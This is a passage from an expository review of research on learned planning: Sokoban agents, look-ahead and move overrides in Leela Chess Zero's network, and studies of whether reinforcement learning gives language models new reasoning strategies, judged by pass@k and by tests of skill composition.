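Success on larger problems is a common test of whether a network has learned an algorithm. Taufeeque and colleagues cite two works that treat such success as evidence of algorithmic reasoning: the study by Guez and colleagues, and *End-to-End Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* by Bansal and colleagues (2022). They also cite a critique, *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, in which Knutson and colleagues (2024) argue that networks of this type fail to generalize or to implement correct algorithms.

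The maze network described earlier, which learned to fill dead ends, helps explain how a network can do well on larger mazes and still deserve this criticism. Filling dead ends works on a maze of any size if there is only one route from start to finish. But if the path splits around a block of wall and rejoins on the other side, every square on the loop has at least two open neighbours, so none of them is a dead end. The filling stops with both routes still open, and the method doesn't choose between them.

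A network that relied on this rule could therefore train on 9×9 mazes and solve 33×33 ones, which have more than thirteen times the area, yet fail on a 9×9 maze with a single loop. Its procedure would be correct for the type of maze it trained on but not for mazes in general, and tests on larger mazes of the same type would not reveal this limit.

The DRC handles loops better than this rule does, because competing directions suppress each other until one route remains. But the same doubt applies to its large-board results. With strengthened kernels, the network can extend a route across a 40×40 board, but the unmodified network could get stuck on an ordinary 10×10 level when two boxes competed for one target. Finding a long route for one box and resolving a small conflict between two boxes are different problems, so progress on one is little evidence of progress on the other.

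### More varied training

If a planner's limits reflect what its training required, more varied training should reduce those limits. The Sokoban experiments partly support this. Guez and colleagues trained networks on 900,000, 10,000 and 1,000 levels. The networks trained on 1,000 levels solved a smaller share even of their own training levels, though one might expect them to memorize so small a set.

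The researchers suspect that exploration is the reason. An agent has to solve a level before it can learn from the solution. A large set contains many easy levels, and what the agent learns from them helps it to solve harder ones for the first time. With few levels, it may never solve some of them, and so has nothing to memorize. If they are right, variety in the training set matters for learning to plan at all, as well as for generalizing. They found very similar results for generalization in Boxworld, a game about opening coloured boxes, with sets of about 22,000, 5,000 and 800 levels.

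Training on harder levels also seems to help. Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) directly on medium levels, and it solved 91.5 per cent of such levels after a billion moves. The replication by Taufeeque and colleagues trained on standard levels and solved 70.4 per cent of medium ones after the same number of moves. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different penalties per move and somewhat different training settings. It also doesn't show whether training on harder levels taught the network new manoeuvres or only made it more reliable at completing familiar ones.

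The levels varied only in layout. The rules, the four moves and the goal stayed the same, so these experiments cannot show whether a planner becomes broader when those vary too. Taufeeque and colleagues mention diverse data and an egocentric environment, in which the agent sees the world from its own position, as conditions under which other researchers found that networks generalize systematically. The Sokoban networks' data was diverse only in that it included many different layouts, and their environment was not egocentric.

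### One architecture in several games

Guez and colleagues also tested the DRC on other tasks. In Boxworld, the agent uses coloured keys to open boxes of the matching colour, each containing another key, until it reaches the goal. A key works only once, so opening the wrong box can leave the agent permanently stuck. After 200 million moves, the DRC solved about 80 per cent of levels and the best ResNet about 50 per cent. By a billion moves, the DRC(3,3) solved nearly all of them. The DRC also learned faster than the ResNets in Mini PacMan, and it set new records on three of five Atari games chosen because they seemed to involve planning.

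Each network learned a single game from scratch, so these results don't show that any of them is a general planner. The networks shared an architecture and, in most cases, training settings, but not learned weights. Guez and colleagues describe the result as approximate planning that is "tailored to the domain".

The path channels give some reason to think that a planner trained on Sokoban would be of little use in Boxworld. A Sokoban plan is a chain of neighbouring squares. In Boxworld, the hard part is choosing the order in which to open the boxes, which depends on which colours match, and a key may open a box on the far side of the board. Kernels that pass a planned push from one square to the next do not represent these colour matches, even if strengthened.

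The same reasoning suggests that training would need to vary the goals, the effects of pushes and the available actions. An agent that receives a different goal in each episode cannot rely on an evaluator that responds only to target squares. If the effect of a push varies, the transition model has to account for the current rules. New actions would similarly tend to broaden the proposal step, which might stay narrow if only the goals varied.

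Architecture, as well as varied training, can help a network generalize. The Sokoban networks never trained on more than four boxes, but the DRC(3,3) still handled seven, probably largely because its convolutional architecture treats every square alike. Without some such built-in regularity, a network might have to train on levels with five, six and seven boxes before it could solve them. Results on more boxes and larger boards may therefore be a poor guide to how a planner would generalize in an environment whose structure its architecture does not match.

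### Testing for a new kind of strategy

None of these tests isolates a new kind of strategy. The seven-box levels and the zig-zags mostly extend familiar tasks. The published level collections may well contain unfamiliar ideas, but their levels are also longer. A direct test would start by choosing one manoeuvre, such as the made-up example in which a box leaves its target and later returns.

The experimenters would have to remove levels that require the manoeuvre from the training set. They would also have to search the record of training episodes for it, because the agent might perform it by accident on other levels and be rewarded for it. The test would need two sets of levels, matched for board size, number of boxes and solution length, with only one set requiring the manoeuvre. If the agent did equally well on both, it would have produced a strategy that no reward had reinforced.

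A failure would also be informative, because researchers could look for the missing step in the path channels. If the second push never appears in any channel, the problem is in the proposal step. If it appears but fades before the agent acts, the network represented the right manoeuvre and then dropped it, so the problem is in how it selects between plans.

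## Chess networks that find a move and do not play it

A network can represent the right move internally and still play a different one. Researchers have found thousands of such cases in Leela Chess Zero, an engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. Leela normally combines a neural network with a tree search, but these studies mostly examine the network alone, which picks a move after a single pass. Even without search, a bot using only a Leela policy network reached ratings above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, far above most amateurs.

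### How Leela learns

Leela's network is a transformer, the architecture behind language models, but it processes the 64 squares of the board instead of a sequence of word fragments. It keeps a list of 768 numbers for each square. In each of its 15 layers, attention heads carry information between squares, and then a feed-forward step transforms each square's numbers separately. After the last layer, a policy head gives every legal move a probability, and a value head estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

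The training data come from games in which the engine plays itself. Before each move, Monte Carlo tree search explores possible continuations. At each position in the tree, it follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

Q(a) is the average result the search has found so far after move a, P(a) is the probability the policy head gives the move, n(a) is the number of times the search has visited it, and N is the total number of visits to all moves. The factor c sets the weight of the second term. The search therefore starts with moves to which the policy head gives a high probability and turns to others as their second term grows.

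Training then adjusts the policy head to match the share of visits that each move received. If p(a) is that share and π(a) the policy's probability, one step with learning rate α changes the move's score by

α (p(a) − π(a)).

In the earlier table, three actions each have a probability of one third. Suppose the search visits A 10 times, B 20 times and C 70 times. With a learning rate of 1, C's score rises by 0.37, while A's falls by 0.23 and B's by 0.13, even if the engine then plays A in the game. By contrast, a policy gradient could not reinforce C specifically until the agent had played it.

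This difference limits what we can infer about policy-gradient agents from Leela. Its training targets include the results of an explicit planner, so the network is directly trained to predict what looking ahead would find. Look-ahead inside Leela is good evidence that a network can contain such a routine and that gradient descent can find it when given these targets, but much weaker evidence that training on rewards alone would produce one.

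### Evidence of look-ahead

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) reported the first evidence that Leela's network considers later moves. They note that the version they studied learned from searches run by an earlier Leela model.

The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. Many such puzzles are easy to solve by recognising a familiar pattern, so they discarded every puzzle in which a tiny Leela network, with 390,000 weights, gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10 per cent. Of the rest, they kept only those in which the full network gave each of those moves at least 50 per cent and the opponent's best reply was easy to predict. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

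In one position, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. A network that looks ahead needs information about the rook's move while it is choosing the knight's. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would store this information at h4, where the rook will land.

They tested the guess with activation patching. They ran the network on the original board and on a slightly altered one, for example with a pawn added, where the winning move no longer worked. Then they copied the activations for one square in one layer from the altered run into the original run and measured how far the correct move's probability fell. They chose alterations that changed the full network's preferred move but hardly affected the tiny network's output, so that simple pattern recognition would mostly miss the difference.

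The researchers measured the effect of patching by the change in the log odds of the correct move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. Patching layer 10 at the landing square of the player's follow-up move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50 to 13 per cent. In each puzzle, 61 squares had no special role, and patching the most influential of them lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

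One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the follow-up move's landing square to the landing square of the move the network is about to play. In the example, this would be from h4 to g6. Deleting that connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles, while deleting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between, such as squares a knight's jump apart. The researchers blocked the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the square where the follow-up move lands. In puzzles with longer solutions, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of cases, which suggests that the network also computes the consequences of the follow-up move.

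Finally, they trained a probe to find where the follow-up move would land, given where the first one did. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

These results apply to a selected kind of position. In 83 per cent of the puzzles, up from 47 per cent before filtering, the opponent replies on the square where the player has just moved, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles, where deleting the special connection had less effect than deleting the rest of the head. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play, so they had evidence of look-ahead but not of search.

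### Longer lines and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves of a line, counting both players' moves. Probes were less accurate for later moves. Accuracy for the seventh move was low, but still higher than for a random network.

The head in layer 12 also seems to carry information back from the fifth move. Whether it does so depends more on the pattern of landing squares, such as an opponent capturing a piece where it has just landed, than on how far ahead the pattern occurs. This suggests the network reuses one operation at several depths, much as the Sokoban network applies the same kernels at every square. But the operation is not fully general, because this head matters most in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer is more active in other lines.

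Cruz also tested whether the network weighs alternatives, using 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves, each of which the policy would choose about half the time. Patching the follow-up move's landing square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move. This would be expected if the consequences of both lines affect the choice, and it is closer to evidence of search than the earlier findings were. But Cruz chose only positions where the policy was already split between two moves, so we cannot infer from the result how many lines the network considers in other positions. Cruz cautions that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

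### Reading a move from the middle of the network

Both studies worked mainly with puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied its failures using a version of the logit lens, a method for reading what a network would output if it stopped partway through.

Each attention or feed-forward step in Leela updates the numbers h at a square by

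h_new = Norm(2.34·h + F(h)).

F is the contribution of that step, and Norm rescales the result to a standard range. To read the network's move after a given layer, the researchers set F to zero in every later step, left the rescaling in place, and passed the result to the usual policy head. The method adds no trained parameters. Some other versions of the lens are trained to reproduce the network's final answer, which would tend to hide any disagreement between the middle layers and the output.

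Training does not require the middle layers to make sense when read this way, so Sandmann and colleagues tested the readings by having the layers play chess against one another. With layers numbered from 0 to 14, the ratings rose from 351 for the input to 1030 after layer 8, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the full network. The readings evidently reflect real chess preferences, but each is still an estimate of what the network would play if it stopped at that layer, not a decision it made.

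The researchers call a puzzle forgotten if some earlier layer solves it but the final output does not. Using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. They also required the full network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 per cent once the preceding moves had been played, so in the forgotten puzzles Leela could finish the winning line even though it did not play the first move.

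Forgetting is less common in ordinary puzzles. The full network solved 88.6 per cent of a general set of 10,000 puzzles, and the reported figures imply that about 450 of its roughly 1,140 failures were forgotten puzzles. In this set, 57 per cent of forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, compared with 26 per cent of solved ones.

Of the 8,648 filtered puzzles, 87.3 per cent involved a sacrifice. Most of the correct moves were checks, captures or both, yet in 68.3 per cent of cases the network played a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the solutions ended in checkmate, and about half of those were mates in two, which require looking only as far as the player's next move. The researchers also found forgotten puzzles in every other Leela network they examined.

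### A forgotten mate in two

In one forgotten puzzle, the player can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check, and deliver checkmate on the next move. The table shows how the probability of this capture changes through the network, along with those of the two moves with the highest final probabilities.

| Read after | Queen takes f1 | Queen to c8 | Queen to d7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
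| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Layer 6 | 47.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| Final output | 5.8% | 37.0% | 24.7% |

Captures that give check look attractive at first sight, so the high probability after layer 0 is not evidence of look-ahead. Two other queen captures with check, on h2 and g3, also started with substantial probabilities, though both lose. By layer 12 their probabilities had fallen to about 3 and 2 per cent, while that of the winning capture, the only check that works, had risen to 88 per cent.

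Over the last two layers, the odds on the winning capture went from about 7.5 to 1 in favour to 16 to 1 against. The network's top choice became a queen retreat that leaves the player in a losing position.

The value head's estimate for the starting position was also wrong, giving the player a 1.4 per cent chance of winning when a win was available. When the researchers entered the position after the capture as a new input, the estimate was 99.8 per cent. After the retreat to c8, it was 0.3 per cent. In 97.0 per cent of the filtered puzzles, the value head rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the network's own choice.

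The network's weights therefore contain an evaluator that can nearly always tell the two moves apart. But this use of it requires trying each move and running the network again, which amounts to a one-step search, so the 97.0 per cent figure does not show that the same evaluation was available to the policy head when the network selected a move.

### Whether look-ahead failed

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles to see if the look-ahead had broken down. The effects were similar to those on solved puzzles but somewhat smaller. The follow-up move's landing square was again unusually important, and probes predicted that move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, against 90 per cent on solved puzzles. In the mate in two, deleting the single connection in layer 12 reduced the winning capture's final probability from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent.

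In 63.4 per cent of the puzzles where the network found the correct move but did not play it, that move still ranked first after the last attention step, so the final feed-forward step must have displaced it.

It is less certain that look-ahead alone ranked the correct move first. Among forgotten puzzles where patching showed look-ahead and the correct move ranked first after layer 13, deleting the connection cost the move first place in 29.9 per cent. In the rest, other connections may have carried the same information, or a simpler heuristic, such as favouring checks, may have been enough.

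### A learned preference for safety

To find out what displaces these moves, Sandmann and colleagues measured which features of a position each layer favours. They used hand-written scores from Stockfish 8, an older version of a conventional chess engine, for features such as king safety and threats. If c(s) is the score of the current position and c(s_m) the score after move m, a layer's preference for the feature is

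Σ_m π(m) · (c(s_m) − c(s)),

where π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to the move. Early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent. Later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

The researchers then used positions from ordinary games to calculate the direction in which the activations would have to change to alter a preference, and added a multiple of that direction to the activations at every square. The best setting, applied after layer 13, reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats. They had chosen this setting on the general puzzles, where the network solved 519 more but failed 129 it had previously solved. The network also solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles outside that set with this setting. Random directions helped far less.

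This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the forgetting, but the intervention does more than recover forgotten moves. With it, the network also solved 34.4 per cent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. The correct first move in 98.3 per cent of the filtered puzzles was a check, capture or sacrifice, so any intervention that favours such moves should help. Sandmann and colleagues checked for this and found that three of their four safety-related features worked better than their association with these types of move would predict. They have not worked out how the final layer implements the preference.

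Avoiding giving up pieces usually helps a player, so the network's preference for doing so is not simply a defect. Puzzles are unusual because their designers select positions in which the risky move wins. Even so, the full network solves many puzzles that the reading after layer 13 gets wrong, and it is about 600 rating points stronger than play based on that reading.

### What an override means for a planner

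Unlike the planners that failed the corridor puzzle in Sokoban, the network in a forgotten chess puzzle initially ranks the right move first, but a separate preference then outweighs it. A policy that behaves conventionally could therefore contain a general planner. The plan and the preference would be most likely to conflict when the plan looked least like successful play in training.

A Sokoban agent rewarded millions of times for pushing boxes onto targets, for example, might have a strong habit of leaving them there. Even if its planner found a plan that moved a box off its target and back, the habit could stop the agent from carrying it out. The agent would then fail a behavioural test just as an agent with no planner would.

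Leela solves many puzzles that require sacrifices, so the strategy is not new to it. When it finds a sacrifice but does not play it, a habit has overridden a familiar idea in that particular position. The effect might be stronger for a manoeuvre that the network had never used, but nobody has tested this in Leela.

The main factors behind the override do not depend on Leela's unusual training. Sandmann and colleagues point out that nearly every network shares weights between situations and learns what works on average. Agents trained with policy gradients do too, so the override may carry over to them more readily than the look-ahead does, though this is an extrapolation from one kind of network.

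### Recovering the move with search or training

Leela normally plays with search, so Sandmann and colleagues ran the engine on the forgotten puzzles with different search budgets, measured in nodes (positions in the search tree). They compared the full network with a version whose policy head read move preferences from layer 13.

| Search budget (nodes) | Solved with final policy | Solved with layer 13 policy |
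|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

Search recovers nearly all the moves, but the final layer slows the search down. In the search rule given earlier, the second term for an unvisited move is c · P(a) · √N, so the search takes longer to try a move with a low probability. In the mate in two, the winning capture has a probability of 5.8 per cent and the retreat to c8 has 37.0 per cent. All else being equal, the search needs about 41 times as many visits before the capture's term reaches the value the retreat's term had at the start.

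Further training should also help the network play the moves it finds. When the researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on these positions, it gave the correct move 93.1 per cent of its visits on average, so training on them would have pushed the policy towards the solution. The positions most likely never came up in training, so the final layer applied a preference learned from other positions.

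Sandmann and colleagues expect that training on a model's own sampled attempts would rarely correct such a habit, because a policy-gradient agent has no search to find the move for it. The stronger the habit, the less often training would correct it. In the forgotten puzzles, the median probability of the correct first move was 15.9 per cent. At that probability, an agent that sampled its moves would try the correct one about once in six visits to the position. At a probability of one in 10,000, it might never try it.

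Both remedies also need something to correct the network. Tree search applies the exact rules of chess and scores checkmates without using the network, while training can correct the network only if the unusual positions occur. A policy with frozen weights and no external search cannot be corrected in either way.

### Unfamiliar positions and rule variants

Cruz suggested testing whether look-ahead carries over to positions absent from the training data or to chess with slightly different rules. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár ran behavioural tests of this kind on a different, 270-million-weight chess transformer (*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, 2025). It learned by supervised prediction, much as language models do, not from rewards.

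The model consistently chose legal moves in positions very unlike those in its training data, and found good moves in unfamiliar puzzles. In variants including Chess960, which shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, it adapted its basic strategy but played worse than engines with explicit search. The gap was smaller when it played against Lichess users.

Pieces move in Chess960 as they do in ordinary chess, except when castling, so a model can still use most of what it has learned about the consequences of a move. It loses the use of familiar openings and the habits tied to them. These tests judged the moves that the model played, so a weak move could mean that the model never found a better one, or that it found one but followed a habit from ordinary chess instead.

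## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning gives language models new strategies

The Sokoban networks started from random weights, so they had to learn every strategy in training. A language model is pretrained before reinforcement learning begins. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a huge body of text that includes proofs, computer programs and worked solutions to puzzles. The resulting base model can therefore produce many strategies before it receives any reward. If the model later solves a problem in a way that its rewards never reinforced, the method may have come from that text.

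Language models can also plan in writing. A model trained to reason writes intermediate steps before it answers, and each new token depends on the text so far. It can write down an approach, find a flaw in it and try another. These rejected approaches are sampled actions, unlike the routes that a Sokoban agent rejects internally. If the final answer is right, a basic policy gradient makes the whole text more likely, including the false starts. Training can therefore directly reinforce the habit of considering alternatives.

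Most of the experiments use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if wrong. The usual training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy gradient method that samples several answers to the same problem and uses their average reward as the baseline. If all the answers are wrong, every reward equals the baseline and the model learns nothing from that problem.

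### Pass@k

A strategy may seem to appear during training when it was only rare before. To check, researchers sample many answers from the base model. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each answer is independently correct with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose the base model can solve a problem only with a certain trick, which it uses in 1 per cent of its answers. Its pass@1 is 1 per cent, so anyone who samples a single answer will probably conclude that the model cannot solve the problem. But its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 answers is correct, is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92 per cent. If training raises the trick's probability to 60 per cent, someone who compares single answers from before and after may conclude that the model has gained a new ability, although the base model could already produce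 the same solution.

Averaging pass@k over a set of problems can also reveal losses that pass@1 does not show. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5 per cent of the time, while the trained version always solves seven and never solves the other three. Training has raised average pass@1 from 5 to 70 per cent. But the trained model's average stays at 70 per cent as k increases, while the base model's overtakes it at k = 24 and is close to 100 per cent at k = 256.

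### Base models with many attempts

Real models show much the same pattern. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions that other groups had trained on mathematics problems. The models came from the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 families and had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on all six mathematics benchmarks. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained counterpart at k = 128. Tests on programming and on mathematics with images gave similar results.

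When the researchers trained a model themselves, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 steadily fell. They also tried six training algorithms and found only small differences between them. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning did better than its base model at every k. The benchmarks could therefore detect a broader range of abilities, which makes the failure to find one after reinforcement learning more informative.

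Yue and colleagues go further and claim that the trained models' reasoning already exists in what the base models produce. As evidence, they found that the base model predicts the trained model's answers about as well as it predicts the answers it tends to give. This test covered only two problems, with sixteen answers from each model, so it is much weaker evidence than the pass@k curves.

One response was that the training had been too short. In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues introduced ProRL, a recipe for prolonged training, and argued that it let models solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. Four of them then helped test ProRL's models for *The Invisible Leash?* (Fang Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025). That paper compared models question by question, with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question depending on the benchmark. The table shows how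 many questions each pair of models solved at least once.

| Trained model | Solved before and after training | Solved only after | Solved only before |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

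Every model lost more questions than it gained, though both numbers were small compared with the number it kept. The benefit was mostly greater reliability. On a hard graph-colouring task, the ProRL model answered 96 per cent of questions correctly in one attempt, compared with 12 per cent for its base model, but both reached 100 per cent with 2,048 attempts. On a few other puzzles, the ProRL model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts.

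The losses tend to come from problems the base model rarely solves, according to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026). Its explanation is that training can make the model settle on a wrong approach before it samples the right one. If the right approach comes up in 1 per cent of answers, a group of eight samples misses it 92 per cent of the time, while updates from other problems keep changing the weights.

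A model's overall pass@256 can also fall even when it has learned to solve new problems, because it may stop solving others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that some became solvable during ordinary training. As training continued, the model stopped solving a growing number of other problems, so its overall pass@256 reflected little of this progress. When the researchers restricted updates to problems with no correct answers in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks they used.

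### How much a large k can prove

In these experiments, "absent" can only mean that a strategy is too rare to turn up in a realistic number of attempts. A language model's softmax gives every token some probability, so in principle the model could write any solution, and no finite number of failures can prove that a strategy is absent. If the model fails a problem 1,024 times, that shows with 95 per cent confidence only that its chance of success is below about 0.3 per cent. For training, however, a strategy that appears once in a million answers is almost as unreachable as one with zero probability.

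Chance also affects the question-by-question counts. If a model solves a question once in 4,096 attempts on average, it will solve that question in only about 63 per cent of tests with 4,096 attempts. Two tests of the same model would often give different results for such a question, so some of the gains and losses in the table are probably noise. But noise alone should produce about as many gains as losses, whereas the ProRL models lost three to five times as many questions as they gained.

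Lucky guesses are a more serious concern when k is very large. Every answer on AIME, an American mathematics competition, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would almost certainly hit the right one at least once in 8,192 tries. Wu and colleagues report that, with that many attempts per problem, the base model answered 93.3 per cent of the 2024 problems correctly at least once and ProRL-1.5B-v1 answered 83.3 per cent, a difference of three problems out of 30. Training made some models give fewer different final answers, so the base model may simply have had more chances to guess right.

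Guessing does not explain the pattern at smaller k. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models could solve, those with success rates below 5 per cent. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23. On AIME, the base model had one for five of six problems, and the trained model for four. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

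### Learning to combine known skills

Standard benchmarks may be a poor place to look for new abilities, because base models can already solve most of the problems. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore invented a task for *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* in which they controlled what the model knew. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, such as one that removes repeated letters and one that reverses the string, and gave them meaningless names. Applying these two in turn changes "hello" to "helo" and then to "oleh". The model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first learned what each function does by training on its own correct answers. The researchers then hid the definitions and used reinforcement learning to train it to predict the result of two functions applied in a row. They tested it on functions that had not appeared in this second stage.

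Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90 per cent, but accuracy stayed below 25 per cent for pairs and close to zero for longer chains. When trained on pairs, the model solved 64 per cent of new pairs. It also did better on longer chains, which it had not been trained on. Accuracy was about 30 per cent for chains of three functions and 15 per cent for chains of four, compared with 5 per cent and 1 per cent after training on single functions.

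Yuan and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs. This method samples answers, discards the wrong ones and trains the model to imitate the rest. It reached only 15 per cent on pairs and never more than 2.6 per cent on chains of three.

The model had not fully learned to combine functions. If it applied each function correctly 80 per cent of the time, and errors were independent, it would solve 64 per cent of pairs and 51 per cent of three-function chains, but its actual score on three-function chains was much lower. Some functions lengthen the string, which may make later steps harder, but the model may also have failed to track how the functions were nested.

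For chains of five functions, the trained model's lead over the model it started from grew from 4 percentage points at k = 1 to about 25 at k = 1,024. Yuan and colleagues take the widening gap as clear evidence of a new skill, because they expect sharpening to shrink it. But sharpening can also widen the gap if the strategy was rare before training. If training raised a strategy's probability from 0.01 to 1 per cent, the gap in pass@k would be about 1 point at k = 1 and 90 points at k = 256, and would only close when k reached the tens of thousands. The result shows that training made a very rare success much more common, but not that the success was new.

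Their transfer test is more persuasive. In Countdown, a player combines given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target, for example making 99 from 95, 14 and 18. The researchers taught a model the basic skills of both Countdown and the string task, then used reinforcement learning only on strings. Training on combined string functions raised its accuracy on three-number Countdown problems from 17 to 35 per cent. Training on single functions raised it only to 20 per cent, so practice at combining functions produced most of the gain. A model without the basic Countdown skills failed completely. The first model evidently learned something about combining steps that carried over to a task with different steps, provided it already knew those steps.

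Training on Countdown itself can also produce new combinations. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How does RL Post-training induce Skill Composition?*, drew each solution as a tree, so (a + b) × (c − d) has a different shape from a + (b × (c − d)). Trained models solved problems with more numbers than they had practised on, and problems that required tree shapes they had not seen. New shapes test recombination better than longer chains do, because the model cannot produce them by continuing a familiar pattern.

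Other experiments found that models do not learn to combine skills so readily. In *OMEGA* (2025), a set of controlled mathematics problems, models trained on two skills separately often scored above 69 per cent on each, but almost always failed when a problem needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that practice on separate skills did not reliably transfer to combined tasks, while practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills. Both results fit those of Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned to combine functions only when the training problems required it.

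*Select and Improve* (2026) challenges their conclusion more strongly. It trained models with reinforcement learning on problems made of three to five parts. Models that had already seen two-part solutions in earlier fine-tuning learned to solve these longer problems, but models that had learned only the individual skills did not improve, even though the training problems required combining them.

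*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found something similar with chains of four string functions. Accuracy stayed below 3 per cent with reinforcement learning from the start. A supervised warm-up on combinations raised it to about 40 per cent, and reinforcement learning with half the training budget then raised it to about 50 per cent. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reused the functions of Yuan and colleagues and also found that reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning substantially improved the model's ability to combine them.

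These results conflict less if reinforcement learning needs a few successful combinations to start from. Llama had probably seen a lot of code with nested function calls in pretraining, and training on pairs gave it a fairly easy first step. Chains of four yielded almost no correct answers to reinforce. The experiment by Yuan and colleagues is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen and extend the ability to combine skills, but it cannot show that reinforcement learning created that ability.

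### Puzzles that the base model never solved

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can work on problems that the model never solves at the start. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. They devised new puzzles and a new programming language for building the factories, so the model could not have seen either in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the factory has to accept every tape that contains a certain sequence of colours. Before this training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each.

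The model learned nothing from pass-or-fail rewards, because it had no successes to reinforce. Sun and colleagues first gave it partial credit for each test case that a factory handled correctly. This soon stopped helping, and fewer than 1 per cent of the factories passed every test. They then switched back to pass-or-fail rewards. Accuracy barely changed for about 450 training steps, then suddenly rose to nearly 100 per cent on both training and test puzzles.

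The model had learned a procedure that it could not practically have produced before. But the researchers had provided the intermediate steps by awarding partial credit, which fits the earlier argument that gradient descent finds an algorithm only if performance keeps improving along the way. The test puzzles also came from the same family as the training puzzles, so the model applied its new procedure only to new instances of a familiar kind of puzzle.

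Manufactoria does not show how the model put the procedure together. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built a simpler task in which they could classify every step. They pretrained a small transformer from scratch on rules for rewriting strings. One rule might replace "ae" with "c" and another "bc" with "a". Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for reducing a long string to a single target letter within 256 tokens, whatever steps it took. On harder problems, the model would run out of tokens if it applied only one rule at a time.

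Given 1,024 attempts, the pretrained model solved 10 of 16 problems at the easiest of five difficulty levels, then 3, 1, 0 and 0 at the harder levels. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts by learning shortcuts. For example, the two rules above turn "bae" into "bc" and then "a", but the trained model learned to go straight from "bae" to "a". It also learned to apply two unrelated rules in a single step. Neither kind of step had appeared in pretraining.

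Rejection fine-tuning produced plenty of shortcuts as well, but many of them broke the rules. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute the difference to how GRPO uses failed attempts. For any feature of an answer, the direction of its update depends on

(share of successes with the feature) − (share of failures with the feature).

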